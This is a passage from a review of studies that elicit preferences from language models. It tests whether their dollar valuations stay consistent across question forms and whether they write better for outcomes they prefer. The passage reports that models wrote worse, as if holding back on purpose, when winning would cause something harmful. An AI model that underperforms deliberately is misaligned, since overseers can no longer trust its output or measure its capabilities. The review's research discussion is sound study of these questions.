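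If the answers reflect a single set of dollar values, the two kinds of question must give consistent results. Suppose a model's average answers imply that the person would pay up to $500 for a hotel room listed at $400, and up to $620 for another listed at $450. The first room is worth $100 more than its price and the second $170 more, so the second price would have to rise by $70 to make the person indifferent between them. If the model is asked directly for that increase and its average answer is $20, the two methods differ by $50.

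The group splits every answer into three parts, which correspond closely to the variance formula for contexts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utilities + persistent discrepancy + noise

Averaging more answers reduces the noise but not the discrepancy. With 15 answers to each of 300 questions, for every model the group rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values explained its answers. The remaining misfit was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Noise is a poor explanation for the hotel misfit, because individual answers would have to scatter by about $430 around an average price of $550 to produce even the smallest misfit, $104.

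The flight results again show why effect size and significance should be considered separately. Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons for Gemini 3.5 Flash and in only 5 of 18 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Yet the overall misfit was larger for Qwen, at 5.0% of the price compared with 2.1% for Gemini. Qwen's answers are probably noisier, which makes real differences harder to detect and slightly inflates the misfit.

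In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. Ford and colleagues also divided a change, such as a longer flight, into smaller steps and summed the model's price for each. The total differed from the price the model gave when asked directly about the whole change. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap was 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with sixteen. Rounding may account for part of this, because a model that answers in round numbers will misprice every small step.

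These results concern predictions about a described person, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own values. The test also assumes that the person values an offer at its worth minus its price, which isn't true of someone with a fixed budget. That may matter most for the hotels, whose prices ran from $100 to $1,000 a night. People also give different prices when the question changes form, and without human answers to the same questions we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than people. But the study shows that an average can be precise and still depend heavily on the form of the question.

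### Preferences and effort

All of these tests compare one kind of answer with another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* elicited utilities from seven recent models and also tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred.

The researchers first needed tasks on which a model could do better if it tried. Even forcefully telling a model to do its best made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it did improve the models' writing. The researchers therefore used persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that its text was entered in a competition and that winning would bring about a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models then judged which of two texts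 was better, and the researchers kept only unanimous verdicts.

No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when it preferred the outcome. The size of the utility difference did not matter either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. Asking for maximum effort did improve the writing on all four tasks, and calling the model a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one improved the essays and the abstracts.

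These comparisons make the null result informative, because they show that the models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed. The models had also read the outcomes, since they wrote worse, as if holding back, when winning would cause something plainly harmful. The researchers conclude that the elicited preferences do not motivate behaviour as human desires do, so apparently misaligned preferences are probably not a safety concern.

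The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. Developers train models to write well whatever is at stake, so effort may be one of the behaviours least likely to depend on preferences. A preference could still affect which option a model recommends or which requests it refuses, and Trhlik and colleagues cite work that links elicited preferences to both. An experimenter could test this by giving a model a realistic task, letting it choose between two actions with different side effects, and checking whether its choices follow the utilities fitted to its one-letter answers.
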